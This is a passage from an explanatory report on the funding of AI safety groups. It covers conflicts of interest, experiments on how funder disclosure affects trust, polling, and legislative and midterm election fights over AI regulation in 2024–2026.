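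That overstates how exposed Redwood was at the time. Coefficient had already awarded the grant and would not have withdrawn it if share prices had fallen the following week, though a fall could affect the next grant.

Redwood's main known funder distributes the wealth of a couple who invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. If that affected Redwood, it should have made Redwood harsher on OpenAI. But OpenAI chose the investigators and controlled what they could see, and Redwood might want to be invited back, which would make it gentler. Nobody knows how strong either pressure is, so they can't be assumed to cancel out.

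Any fee would matter too, because it would have given Redwood a reason to please OpenAI. If OpenAI paid nothing, Coefficient's donors were in effect subsidising an investigation that OpenAI needed. A short statement of who paid for the work and who could edit the report would resolve most of these concerns.

Researchers could test whether these ties soften criticism by comparing what safety groups wrote about similar failures at Anthropic and OpenAI, such as a missed safety test or a late incident report. Readers would rate the severity of the criticism with the companies' names removed. This would be more informative than any single report. If groups whose funders hold Anthropic shares were consistently milder about Anthropic, while other groups treated the two companies alike, the capture argument would have much stronger support than it has now.

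### Three replies

Defenders of these donors say that the donors held their views before the shares had any value, that they have given or pledged the shares to charity, and that strict rules would cost Anthropic money. All three arguments have some merit, but none removes the conflict of interest. A person has a conflict of interest when she has to judge a matter and has a stake in the outcome that could sway a reasonable person. The conflict comes from her position rather than her conduct, so a judge who owns shares in a company has one even if she rules against the company.

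Moskovitz and Tuna's early belief in AI risk explains why they took up the cause, but not how they will respond to new evidence, such as evidence that Anthropic has made the race more dangerous. Accepting that evidence would mean accepting that their own investment had helped to cause the problem. Moskovitz has gone some way towards accepting this. He told the Times that he and Tuna "invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

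Giving the shares to a nonprofit removes the personal profit, but their value still affects how much the nonprofit can grant. If the stake is worth $12 billion, a nonprofit that spends 5% of it a year could give away $600 million annually, well above what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. Someone who has already decided to give away most of his fortune may care more about that budget than about his personal wealth.

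A compulsory slowdown could leave Anthropic paying for computing power it wasn't allowed to use fully, since the company has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. Donors can still support strict rules but favor the ones that hurt Anthropic least, perhaps without noticing.

Moskovitz may also have an opposing financial interest. He made his fortune at Facebook, now Meta, and strict AI laws could reduce the value of any Meta shares he still owns. Working out which interest is larger would require knowing the size of both holdings, and his spokesman won't even say which nonprofit has the Anthropic shares.

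## How knowledge of a funder changes trust

A foundation gains little from funding an expert if legislators stop believing her once they learn who funds her. Researchers study this reaction by giving people the same piece of work and randomly varying which funder is named, so any difference in how people judge the work must come from the funder's name.

### Three made-up drugs

In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three invented drugs. Some trials were large, blinded and carefully run, some were mediocre and some were poor. Each summary reported funding from a drug company or from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, or didn't mention funding. The researchers assigned rigour and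 funding at random, then asked the physicians how rigorous they thought the trial was, how much they believed the results and whether they would prescribe the drug.

Company funding lowered all three ratings. The odds that a physician would be willing to prescribe the drug were 0.68 times as high when a company was named as the funder as when no funding was mentioned. If half of physicians would prescribe it with no funder mentioned, about 40% would with a company named. The NIH's name helped, according to NEJM Clinician. The odds of prescribing after a company-funded trial were 0.52 times those after an NIH-funded one, so if half would prescribe after the NIH-funded trial, about 34% would after the company-funded one.

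The funding reduced trust in the best trials about as much as in the worst. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, reports that this worried the researchers, who thought a trial's methods should matter more to its credibility than its funding.

The trial's methods mattered more than its funder. The odds that a physician would prescribe the drug were about three times as high after a rigorous trial as after a mediocre one. If the effects of methods and funding simply multiply, and half the physicians would prescribe after a mediocre NIH-funded trial, about 61% would after a rigorous company-funded one. The physicians trusted companies less, but they still gave company research considerable weight.

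Commentators disagreed about whether the physicians were right to be sceptical. The New England Journal of Medicine published the experiment with an editorial called "Believe the data", while a post on the journal's site, *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), took the opposite side. The sceptics have a good case, since readers can't detect selective publication from a trial's methods.

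### Two trials that found no discount

The physicians in that experiment knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying funding disclosures. Each also read several summaries, so the changes in funding were easy to notice. Both could have made the physicians act more sceptical than they would be at work. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* notes that most physicians say they would discount findings from a source with a conflict of interest, and people who know they are being watched may try to act as they say they would.

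Two later experiments avoided some of these problems. A French team published one in 2014 as *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*. The team gave 354 general practitioners, who didn't know what the experiment was about, one summary each of a real company-funded trial. Some versions left out the funding, some reported it, and some also reported the researchers' own ties to companies. Compared with doctors who saw neither, those who saw only the funding were 0.2 points more confident in the conclusions on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who saw both were 0.4 points less confident, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

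Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, gave 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. Company funding made almost no difference to how credible they found the trial. But on a ten-point scale, they rated it 0.8 points more credible when the drug failed than when it worked. They seem to have been suspicious of positive results regardless of who funded the trial.

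These results conflict with the American one less than they seem to. American physicians' confidence dropped by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, but the French trial was designed to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, so it could have missed an effect as small as the American one. Doctors probably do trust company-funded research a little less, mostly when something draws their attention to the funder.

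### Kellogg's and its partners

In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey of 4,464 Americans, 58% said they would trust research less if an industry group had paid for it. If the government had paid for it, 28% said they would trust it less, 23% said they would trust it more, and about half said it would make no difference.

In 2017, John Besley and colleagues at Michigan State University tested how people react to mixed sponsorship. They asked participants to judge a plan to study a health risk in food. The plan involved scientists from a university, a government agency, a campaigning non-profit, the cereal company Kellogg's, or some combination of these, and each participant saw one of the 15 possible versions. When Kellogg's was involved, 77% of participants had something negative to say about the partnership, compared with 28% when it wasn't. Adding a non-profit to a partnership with Kellogg's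 helped slightly, and adding a government agency hardly helped.

If people react to funders as they did to research partners in the experiment, an AI research group that gets a tenth of its budget from an AI company may lose much of the trust it would lose if the company funded it entirely. In that case, METR's refusal of company money would protect its reputation better than a cap would. But the partners in the experiment were to help do the research, and a donor who only gives money may seem less threatening.

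Researchers know much less about how people react to foundations and billionaires. The nearest comparison is the non-profit in Besley's experiment, which people objected to far less than Kellogg's. But a foundation usually has a rich person behind it, and people's reactions may depend a good deal on how the funder is described. "A charity that funds malaria nets" and "a Facebook billionaire who invested in Anthropic" could both describe the funder of the same AI safety grant. The first description might get a mild reaction, like the non-profit did, and the second a reaction closer to the one Kellogg's got. This is a guess, because the experiments on companies do not test it.

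### Attack ads from groups nobody knows

Studies of political advertising give better evidence on hidden donors. An attack ad can hurt the candidate who pays for it, because viewers blame the attacker, but an outside group with a pleasant name and no history has little reputation to lose. In an experiment published in 2015, Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found that an attack from an unknown group worked better than the same attack from a candidate. Telling viewers about the group's donors removed the advantage. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky had similarly reported in 2013 that people who saw information about a group's donors became more supportive of the candidate it had attacked.

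So anonymity has some value to a donor even when viewers know that someone must have paid, perhaps because people don't think about missing information unless something reminds them of it. A 501(c)(4) group campaigning on either side of AI policy could benefit in the same way. However, these experiments concern attacks on candidates, and viewers who can use party to judge a candidate may have no similar guide for an AI bill.

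Voters can also learn something about a policy from a funder's name. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing, very complicated car insurance measures. The political scientist Arthur Lupia interviewed 339 voters in Los Angeles. Those who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like people who understood the details. They used the industry's money as a clue to whom each measure would help.

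#### Trusting the speaker less and agreeing anyway

People can lose trust in a speaker without changing their minds about what the speaker proposes. A voter who learns that an Anthropic investor funds a think tank may decide that its director is biased and still want AI companies to report serious incidents, because the voter already wanted that or found the argument good. Surveys that only measure trust in the director would overstate how much the disclosure hurt the cause.

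A source's effect on how persuasive an argument is can also fade. In a 1951 experiment, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students articles on disputed questions, attributing each to either a trusted or a distrusted source. For example, they attributed an article on whether an atomic submarine was feasible to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first, the trusted sources changed roughly three times as many opinions as the distrusted ones. Four weeks later, the difference had disappeared. The students apparently remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

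The effect of disclosing a funder at a hearing could fade by the time of the vote. An opponent who repeats the funder's name every week can prevent that, which is one reason a political campaign against a funder may do more damage than a line in a tax return.

### Whom Americans trust on AI

AI companies have very little public trust to lose. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 74% of Americans had not much trust or none in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. In a Gallup and Bentley University poll, 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

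The figures depend on what the pollster asks. Fathom (2025), which promotes independent checks on AI systems, found that 50% trusted technology companies to govern AI and 35% trusted the federal government. Independent experts were the most trusted, at 56%. Fathom has an interest in that result, but others have found something similar. Navigator Research, a polling project aligned with the Democrats, also found in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that independent experts outside government and the industry were the most trusted to regulate AI. A survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict rules, asked who should decide how advanced AI develops. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations were the top three choices, and technology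 companies came fourth.

Neither major US party is widely trusted to handle AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

Being seen as independent therefore matters a lot in this debate, and it is unclear whether AI safety groups whose donors own Anthropic shares count as independent. The pollsters didn't define "independent", so a safety group can't use the figures to work out how many of the people who trust independent experts would still trust its own experts after reading its list of donors.

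Trust in scientists had also begun to divide along party lines before anyone in the administration attacked their funders. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that Democrats and Republicans differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, although AI itself was not a polarised issue.

### Polls before and after the September attacks

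The Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism began in mid-September 2026, as Scribner reported at the time. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reports that critics saw the attacks as a distraction from growing public concern about AI. By November, the movement also faced accusations of cult-like behaviour, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

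Support for regulation was still high afterwards. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

| Answer | Before the attacks | After they began |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (Quinnipiac, March) | 53% (Quinnipiac, September) |
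| AI is developing too fast | 63% (Pew, February) | 64% (AP-NORC, 24–28 September) |
| The US needs more regulation of AI | 60% (Navigator, December 2025) | 66% (Navigator, October) |

The small fall in the first row could be due to chance. Two polls the size of the March one, about 1,400 people each, can differ by nearly four points even if opinion hasn't changed.

The second row is less reliable than it looks, because the two organisations gave respondents different answer options. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 16% were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a speed. Among Pew's respondents who did pick a speed, 75% said "too quickly". The share worried about speed could therefore have fallen by ten points between February and September, or not at all.

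Only Navigator found a clear rise, and it covers ten months, most of them before the attacks. A lot else happened in that time. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes AI company leaders calling for a slowdown and data centres becoming an issue in the midterm elections. Quinnipiac's pollsters also mention recent warnings about rogue AI agents.

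These other events could also have changed opinion, so rising concern does not show that the attacks had no effect. Suppose that support for more regulation would have risen from 60% to 70% without the attacks, and that the attacks lowered it by four points. Navigator would have found 66%. It would also have found 66% if other events had added six points and the attacks had done nothing, or if other events had added three points and the attacks had backfired and added another three.

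In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compiles five surveys for Our World in Data, limited to those that recruited people at random. All five found more Americans negative than positive about AI. In Pew's survey, 52% were negative and 9% were positive, with most of the rest choosing a middle answer. This is good evidence that public worry is real and doesn't depend on one pollster's wording, which counts against the claim that safety groups' own polls produced it. The surveys can't be used to test the effect of the attacks, because four of the five took place before them.

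#### Republicans and the attacks

If the attacks worked, they probably worked best on Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 29% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious in a poll on 18–21 September. The AP-NORC poll found a similar gap on speed, with 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats saying "too fast". In June, before the attacks, Pew found a gap of only seven points on whether people were more concerned than excited.

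The polls don't show that the attacks widened the gap, because the pollsters asked different questions. A moderately worried Republican could be more concerned than excited without calling the risks very serious. Republicans had also not turned against regulation. In October, Navigator found that 61% of them wanted more of it, a slightly higher share than among independents.

The polls are also limited because they measure opinions about AI, while the attacks were aimed at the effective altruism movement, which few Americans knew much about. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, a post on the movement's own forum, reports that 19% of 6,130 people claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but only 2.6% passed the strictest checks on whether they really had. For most people, then, the attacks were an unflattering introduction to the movement rather than news about an organisation they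 trusted.

Publicity about a funder could leave opinion on regulation unchanged and still hurt safety groups later, when one of them testifies and an opponent mentions its donors. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, asked roughly 5,600 adults what they knew and thought of the movement. Repeating that survey would be a direct test. It would at least show whether the movement's reputation had changed, although other news might also explain any change.

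### An experiment on an AI advocate's funder

No published experiment appears to have varied who pays an AI safety advocate. It would be fairly cheap to run. Participants would read a page of testimony in favour of a bill that requires AI companies to report serious incidents. The words would be identical for everyone, but the description of the witness's funding would vary at random:

- no mention of funding
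- an AI company that the bill would cover
- a charitable foundation
- the same foundation, described as the fortune of a billionaire who invested in Anthropic
- thousands of small donors
- the foundation and the AI company together

Another group would read no testimony. Everyone would then say whether they supported the bill, and those who had read testimony would also say how much they trusted the witness. If the version disclosing billionaire funding cut trust by a lot but left support unchanged, safety groups could worry less about disclosure hurting their cause. If it lowered support below the level among people who had read nothing, testifying would have been worse for the bill than not testifying.

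The testimony should contain one claim that readers can check and one they can't, because a sensible reader would mainly discount the second. Researchers could also show half the participants an attack on effective altruism beforehand, which would measure the effect of the attacks far better than the polls can. They should hide the experiment's purpose, given what happened with the French doctors, and question participants again after a month to see whether the effect has faded.

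The experiment would need about 435 people in each group, or roughly 3,000 across the seven groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in trust as large as the American physicians' drop in confidence. Detecting a drop half that size would take four times as many people. A safety foundation or an AI company would be an awkward choice to fund the experiment.

### Officials, legislators and journalists

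Results from the public may not apply to the people whom advocates most want to reach. The political scientist Carey Doberstein gave civil servants in a Canadian province summaries of policy research and randomly changed the author's affiliation. The civil servants found academic work much more credible than work from think tanks or advocacy groups, even when the content was the same. This suggests that a university centre can make foundation-funded research more credible to officials, as long as they look at the affiliation and not the funding.

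Legislators may react to money in the opposite way from voters. In a field experiment with 191 congressional offices, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an advocacy group seeking meetings about a bill. The group told some offices that the attendees were local constituents and others that they were local campaign donors. The member of Congress or the chief of staff attended in 2.4% of cases when the office expected constituents and in 12.5% when it expected donors. A foundation that funds a think tank can't contribute to a campaign, so the result doesn't apply directly to it. The result fits super PAC donors better.

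Congressional staff also meet the same groups repeatedly. An aide who has found a group's last ten briefings accurate can judge it better by that record than by its list of donors. But staff also have to consider how the group will look to others. A senator may trust a safety group completely and still keep its name off her bill, because an opponent could use its donors against her. An experiment that measured only her trust in the group would not detect this concern.

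Journalists decide whether their readers learn who funds an expert, and they often leave it out. In 2023 Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less military foreign policy, examined how three leading American newspapers covered military aid to Ukraine. Think tanks with money from the defence industry accounted for 85% of the think-tank mentions, and the papers rarely told readers about the money. A reader who would trust an expert much less because of her funding can't take it into account if the article calls her only a senior fellow.

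At other times journalists focus on the funder, as in Politico's 2023 article on a "billionaire-backed network" of AI advisers. Such coverage gives less space to the experts' arguments than to their salaries. Researchers could test what leads journalists to focus on the funder by asking them to choose expert sources for an imaginary article on an AI bill, then write the sentence that introduces each one. The study would vary each expert's funding at random.

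## Funding ties in fights over AI laws and elections

Since 2024, opponents of AI safety groups have criticized the groups over their donors in most of the big fights over AI laws, and companies opposing the groups have also spent money. The money clearly affected who took part, but it is much harder to find a vote or a clause that changed because someone pointed out a group's funders.

### SB 1047

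In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that propose it and often help draft it. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, and Economic Security California Action, which mostly works on incomes and corporate power. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported both the Action Fund and Encode. Open Philanthropy had given millions of dollars to the Action Fund's sister charity, the Center for AI Safety. Donors worried about catastrophe had helped fund some of the groups behind the bill, an unusually direct link between grants and legislation.

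Opponents used this to present the bill as a fringe movement's project. They also pointed to a possible commercial interest. In July 2024 Pirate Wires, an outlet run by an executive at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, reported that the Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that tests AI models. The company might have sold the audits that the bill would have required. Hendrycks gave up his shares, which addressed the complaint about audits but not the one about donors.

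The bill's critics had interests of their own. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist whose start-up had raised money from Andreessen Horowitz.

The best-documented changes to California's SB 1047 were made at Anthropic's request. In August 2024 legislators adopted several of the company's proposals, including a limit on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and dropped a planned new agency. Both houses then passed the bill by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, writing that it singled out models for their size and cost when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. His veto message did not mention the sponsors' donors. He may have heard complaints about them in private, but he had also heard from the companies and from Nancy Pelosi, so the veto is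 poor evidence that attacks on funders work.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, including Li, how the state should regulate advanced AI. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, and Wiener built SB 53 around that advice. Encode was again a sponsor, but the bill's main idea came from the governor's experts, which probably made the bill harder to dismiss as a donor's project.

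OpenAI tried to narrow California's AI safety law. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, describes a letter in which the company asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, thought this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the main requirements. The law Newsom signed at the end of September 2025 makes a much smaller concession, allowing the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents.

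### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode, which had three full-time employees, also received one.

OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was challenging its change from a non-profit into a more conventional company. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. But Calvin said OpenAI also asked for all his private communications about SB 53.

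OpenAI subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. The subpoena covered every text, email and document he had about OpenAI's governance and investors. Johnston said this amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. NBC News counted at least seven non-profits that OpenAI had subpoenaed, including the Future of Life Institute.

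OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode's support for Musk and its incomplete disclosure of its funding raised fair questions. The company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone with a competing commercial interest, and he said subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the advocacy groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them", and asked whether their backers owned shares in OpenAI's competitors.

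Encode replied that it would hand over no documents because Musk did not fund it. Calvin had heard nothing more from OpenAI by the time he went public in October. Johnston said that if he had simply been asked about Musk's money, he would happily have answered "man I wish". Another target was the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, whose chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. OpenAI suspected a link to Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, but the owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

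O'Leary's question about shares was better than the question about Musk, because Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had a stake in a competitor of OpenAI. But his fund publishes its grants, so OpenAI could have found the one to Encode without sending a deputy. OpenAI also did not need to read what Calvin had written about a bill to learn who funded Encode.

The groups described burdens well beyond legal fees. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover his organisation because of the dispute. The expense of a subpoena is negligible for a company worth half a trillion dollars, but answering one may force a group of three people to stop its other work.

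The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, but Calvin stayed quiet about them until Newsom had signed the bill, because he didn't want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI. Some people at OpenAI objected afterwards. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and said he might be risking his career by saying so.

### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, including cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect in January 2027.

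Between those dates, Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours light regulation, announced that Bores would be its first target. This may have made Hochul more cautious, but technology companies were also lobbying her directly, and she had an obvious reason to copy California's law. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much each of these factors influenced her.

Leading the Future carried out its threat, spending more than $8.1 million against Bores in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Public First, a rival network that Anthropic has supported, spent about $15 million for him (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Many of the advertisements against Bores had little to do with AI. They attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, although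 one of Palantir's founders was among Leading the Future's donors.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, even though the side backing Bores spent nearly twice as much as its opponents. The winning side gained little in policy. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, as Hashim and Irwin point out. Leading the Future may still have wanted the defeat as a warning to other legislators. It would be hard to identify anyone who decided not to write a bill like RAISE because of it, just as it is hard to identify a charity that keeps quiet about its donor.

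### Overriding the states

Congress could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act at once by passing a law that pre-empts state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban that July. Supporters later tried and failed to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

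Safety groups campaigned against the ban, and so did people with no connection to the groups' donors, including 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. The vote was 99–1, so it is very unlikely that any single group's money decided the outcome.

Congress had still not passed a law pre-empting state AI rules by the November 2026 election. The main proposal was the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would set a federal standard and override some state rules. The industry's election money was also meant to secure pre-emption. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that super PACs backed by people from OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz aimed to block state rules and punish legislators who pushed them.

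In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act and has narrower pre-emption. The president would still have to sign it. Hashim's newsletter, Transformer, belongs to a journalism centre that takes money from AI safety donors.

### Coalitions that did not advertise their backers

In spring 2026 the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI had funded the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, which was seeking support in California for child-safety rules that OpenAI favoured. Some of the child-safety groups that had signed up said they hadn't known about the funding. Legislators who saw a list of children's charities could have taken their support as independent, just as AT&T's regulator might have taken the homeless shelter's.

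In a subtler case in New York, the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and several universities, ran advertisements against the RAISE Act. A university that joined to share research could find its name attached to a lobbying campaign. Neither this episode nor OpenAI's seems to have decided a bill, and OpenAI's came only months after its lawyer had demanded to know who was funding Encode.

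### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Besides alleging that distrust was being manufactured, David Sacks argued in 2025 that the resulting laws would protect established companies. That October he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" and blamed it for a rush of state regulation. Sacks, a technology investor, had kept hundreds of holdings in AI-related companies while advising the president.

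The polls are evidence against the idea that donors created the distrust. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, would be his best example of a law that protects established companies, but the law exempts small companies from its main requirements.

### The September 2026 campaign

The attacks intensified sharply a year later. On 8 September 2026, Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon announced his resignation in a thread on X that got more than 170 million views. Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing down, and other laboratory leaders made similar calls. Within about ten days, the Defense Department was criticizing effective altruism in posts. Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called the movement's ideology "dangerous", according to Forlini.

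A memo then circulated in the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", it accurately described the Amodeis' ties to effective altruism, including Daniela Amodei's marriage to Open Philanthropy's former head. It also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without directly linking any of them to Dario Amodei. He says he isn't a member of the effective altruism movement, and his sister has said she does not identify with the term.

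Allied outlets attacked the evaluators. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) faulted METR because its chief executive had once argued for open borders and because it works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither fact bears on the quality of METR's tests. METR published its harshest review of Anthropic a month later.

The campaign does not seem to have stopped the policies it targeted. In October a federal body called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and assigned Michael, who had just called the AI safety movement dangerous, to set up a way to report AI incidents. Incident reporting is the mildest measure safety groups have been asking for. One guess that would explain both the criticism and the policy is that Republicans found it easier to support such measures once they had made clear that they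 were not doing so for effective altruists.

### Ten thousand tweets

Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was spreading these attacks. His analysis, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, appeared in the newsletter Model Republic on 25 September. Johnston is the person OpenAI subpoenaed, and his organisation is part of the dispute.

Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts pushing the story, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", and another was that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time, but they became much more common just after Coxon resigned. Johnston concluded that much of the activity came from overlapping accounts tied to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and Innovation Council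 Action, a political group that supports Trump's AI policy.

Many of these accounts have real links to the industry that readers should know about. But the study can't show what share of the backlash they produced, because Johnston chose the accounts for their part in it. A fair estimate would need a random sample of all posts criticising AI safety groups, with the authors checked for industry ties. Johnston also found active critics with no known ties to the industry, including some on the left who think talk of catastrophe is hype.

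The jump after 8 September is also weak evidence of coordination, because thirty people who dislike AI regulation will all post more in a week when it is the biggest story on the site, even if no one has organised them. The White House memo is better evidence of planning, though it only began circulating after the Defense Department's posts.

Johnston wrote that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets." The defence that people held their views before the money came may also be as true of an investor at Andreessen Horowitz as of a safety researcher.

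### Election money on both sides

By the autumn of 2026, safety advocates were outspending the industry's super PACs on federal candidates. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $27.9 million in super PAC spending from the industry side and $44.4 million from its opponents up to 6 November. Gage runs the Higher Ground Institute, which has roots in progressive politics.

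| | Industry side | Safety side |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC spending on federal races (Gage) | $27.9M | $44.4M |
| New York's 12th district (Sataua) | $8.1M against Bores | $15M for Bores |
| Largest gifts | $25M each from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman | $40M from Anthropic to the non-profit Public First Action |

Totals vary with what people count. Sataua puts the total for all AI super PACs at $79 million, nearly $7 million more than Gage does. For the South Carolina Senate race alone, Gage found $3.2 million in federal filings, while press reports gave $4.8 million. Curi's $48 million figure includes donations by individuals, so it isn't directly comparable to totals for the industry's super PACs.

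These totals are all incomplete. They leave out planned spending, such as the $100 million or more that Innovation Council Action announced in the spring, and general issue advertising, which does not count as support for a candidate. The federal totals also leave out the tens of millions of dollars that Meta put into groups for state elections.

The $44.4 million came from a variety of donors rather than from foundations, since charities such as Coefficient Giving can't fund campaigns. Guardrails Alliance, which raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4) group, gets money from AI company employees and teachers' unions. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded his own super PAC. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving because he feared industry money would frighten politicians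 into silence.

#### Anthropic's restricted gift

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its money on the condition that Public First Action not spend it on elections. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. The condition has some force, but like earmarks at the World Health Organization, it can free up other money. Suppose a group has $10 million from other donors and plans to spend it all on policy work. If a company then gives it $20 million for policy work only, the group can pay for that work with the company's money and spend the original $10 million on elections without breaking the condition.

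The condition would fully restrict Public First Action's spending only if the group had no other money, or had never meant to spend its other money on policy. Outsiders can't check this because the group doesn't have to name its other donors.

#### Leading the Future's troubles

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with pledges of about $100 million. Campaign Legal Center says it copies the cryptocurrency industry's approach of collecting a huge fund and letting legislators worry about it. But Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cancelled a second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff objected. A spokesman for the investor Ron Conway, another donor, said Conway regretted giving.

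Hashim and Irwin found that Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, even though he co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's investigation, says the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules. A super PAC has to report whom it pays, but a payment to a shell company reveals little about where the money ended up.

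### The November results

The industry lost the competitive race on which it spent the most. Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, by 51.1% to 46.7%, after calling her "Data Center Darline". The funding itself became a campaign issue that was easy for voters to understand. Leading the Future also backed Republicans who lost close House races in Montana and North Carolina.

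The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two groups that attacked candidates for being too close to the AI industry, claimed 11 wins out of 11. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

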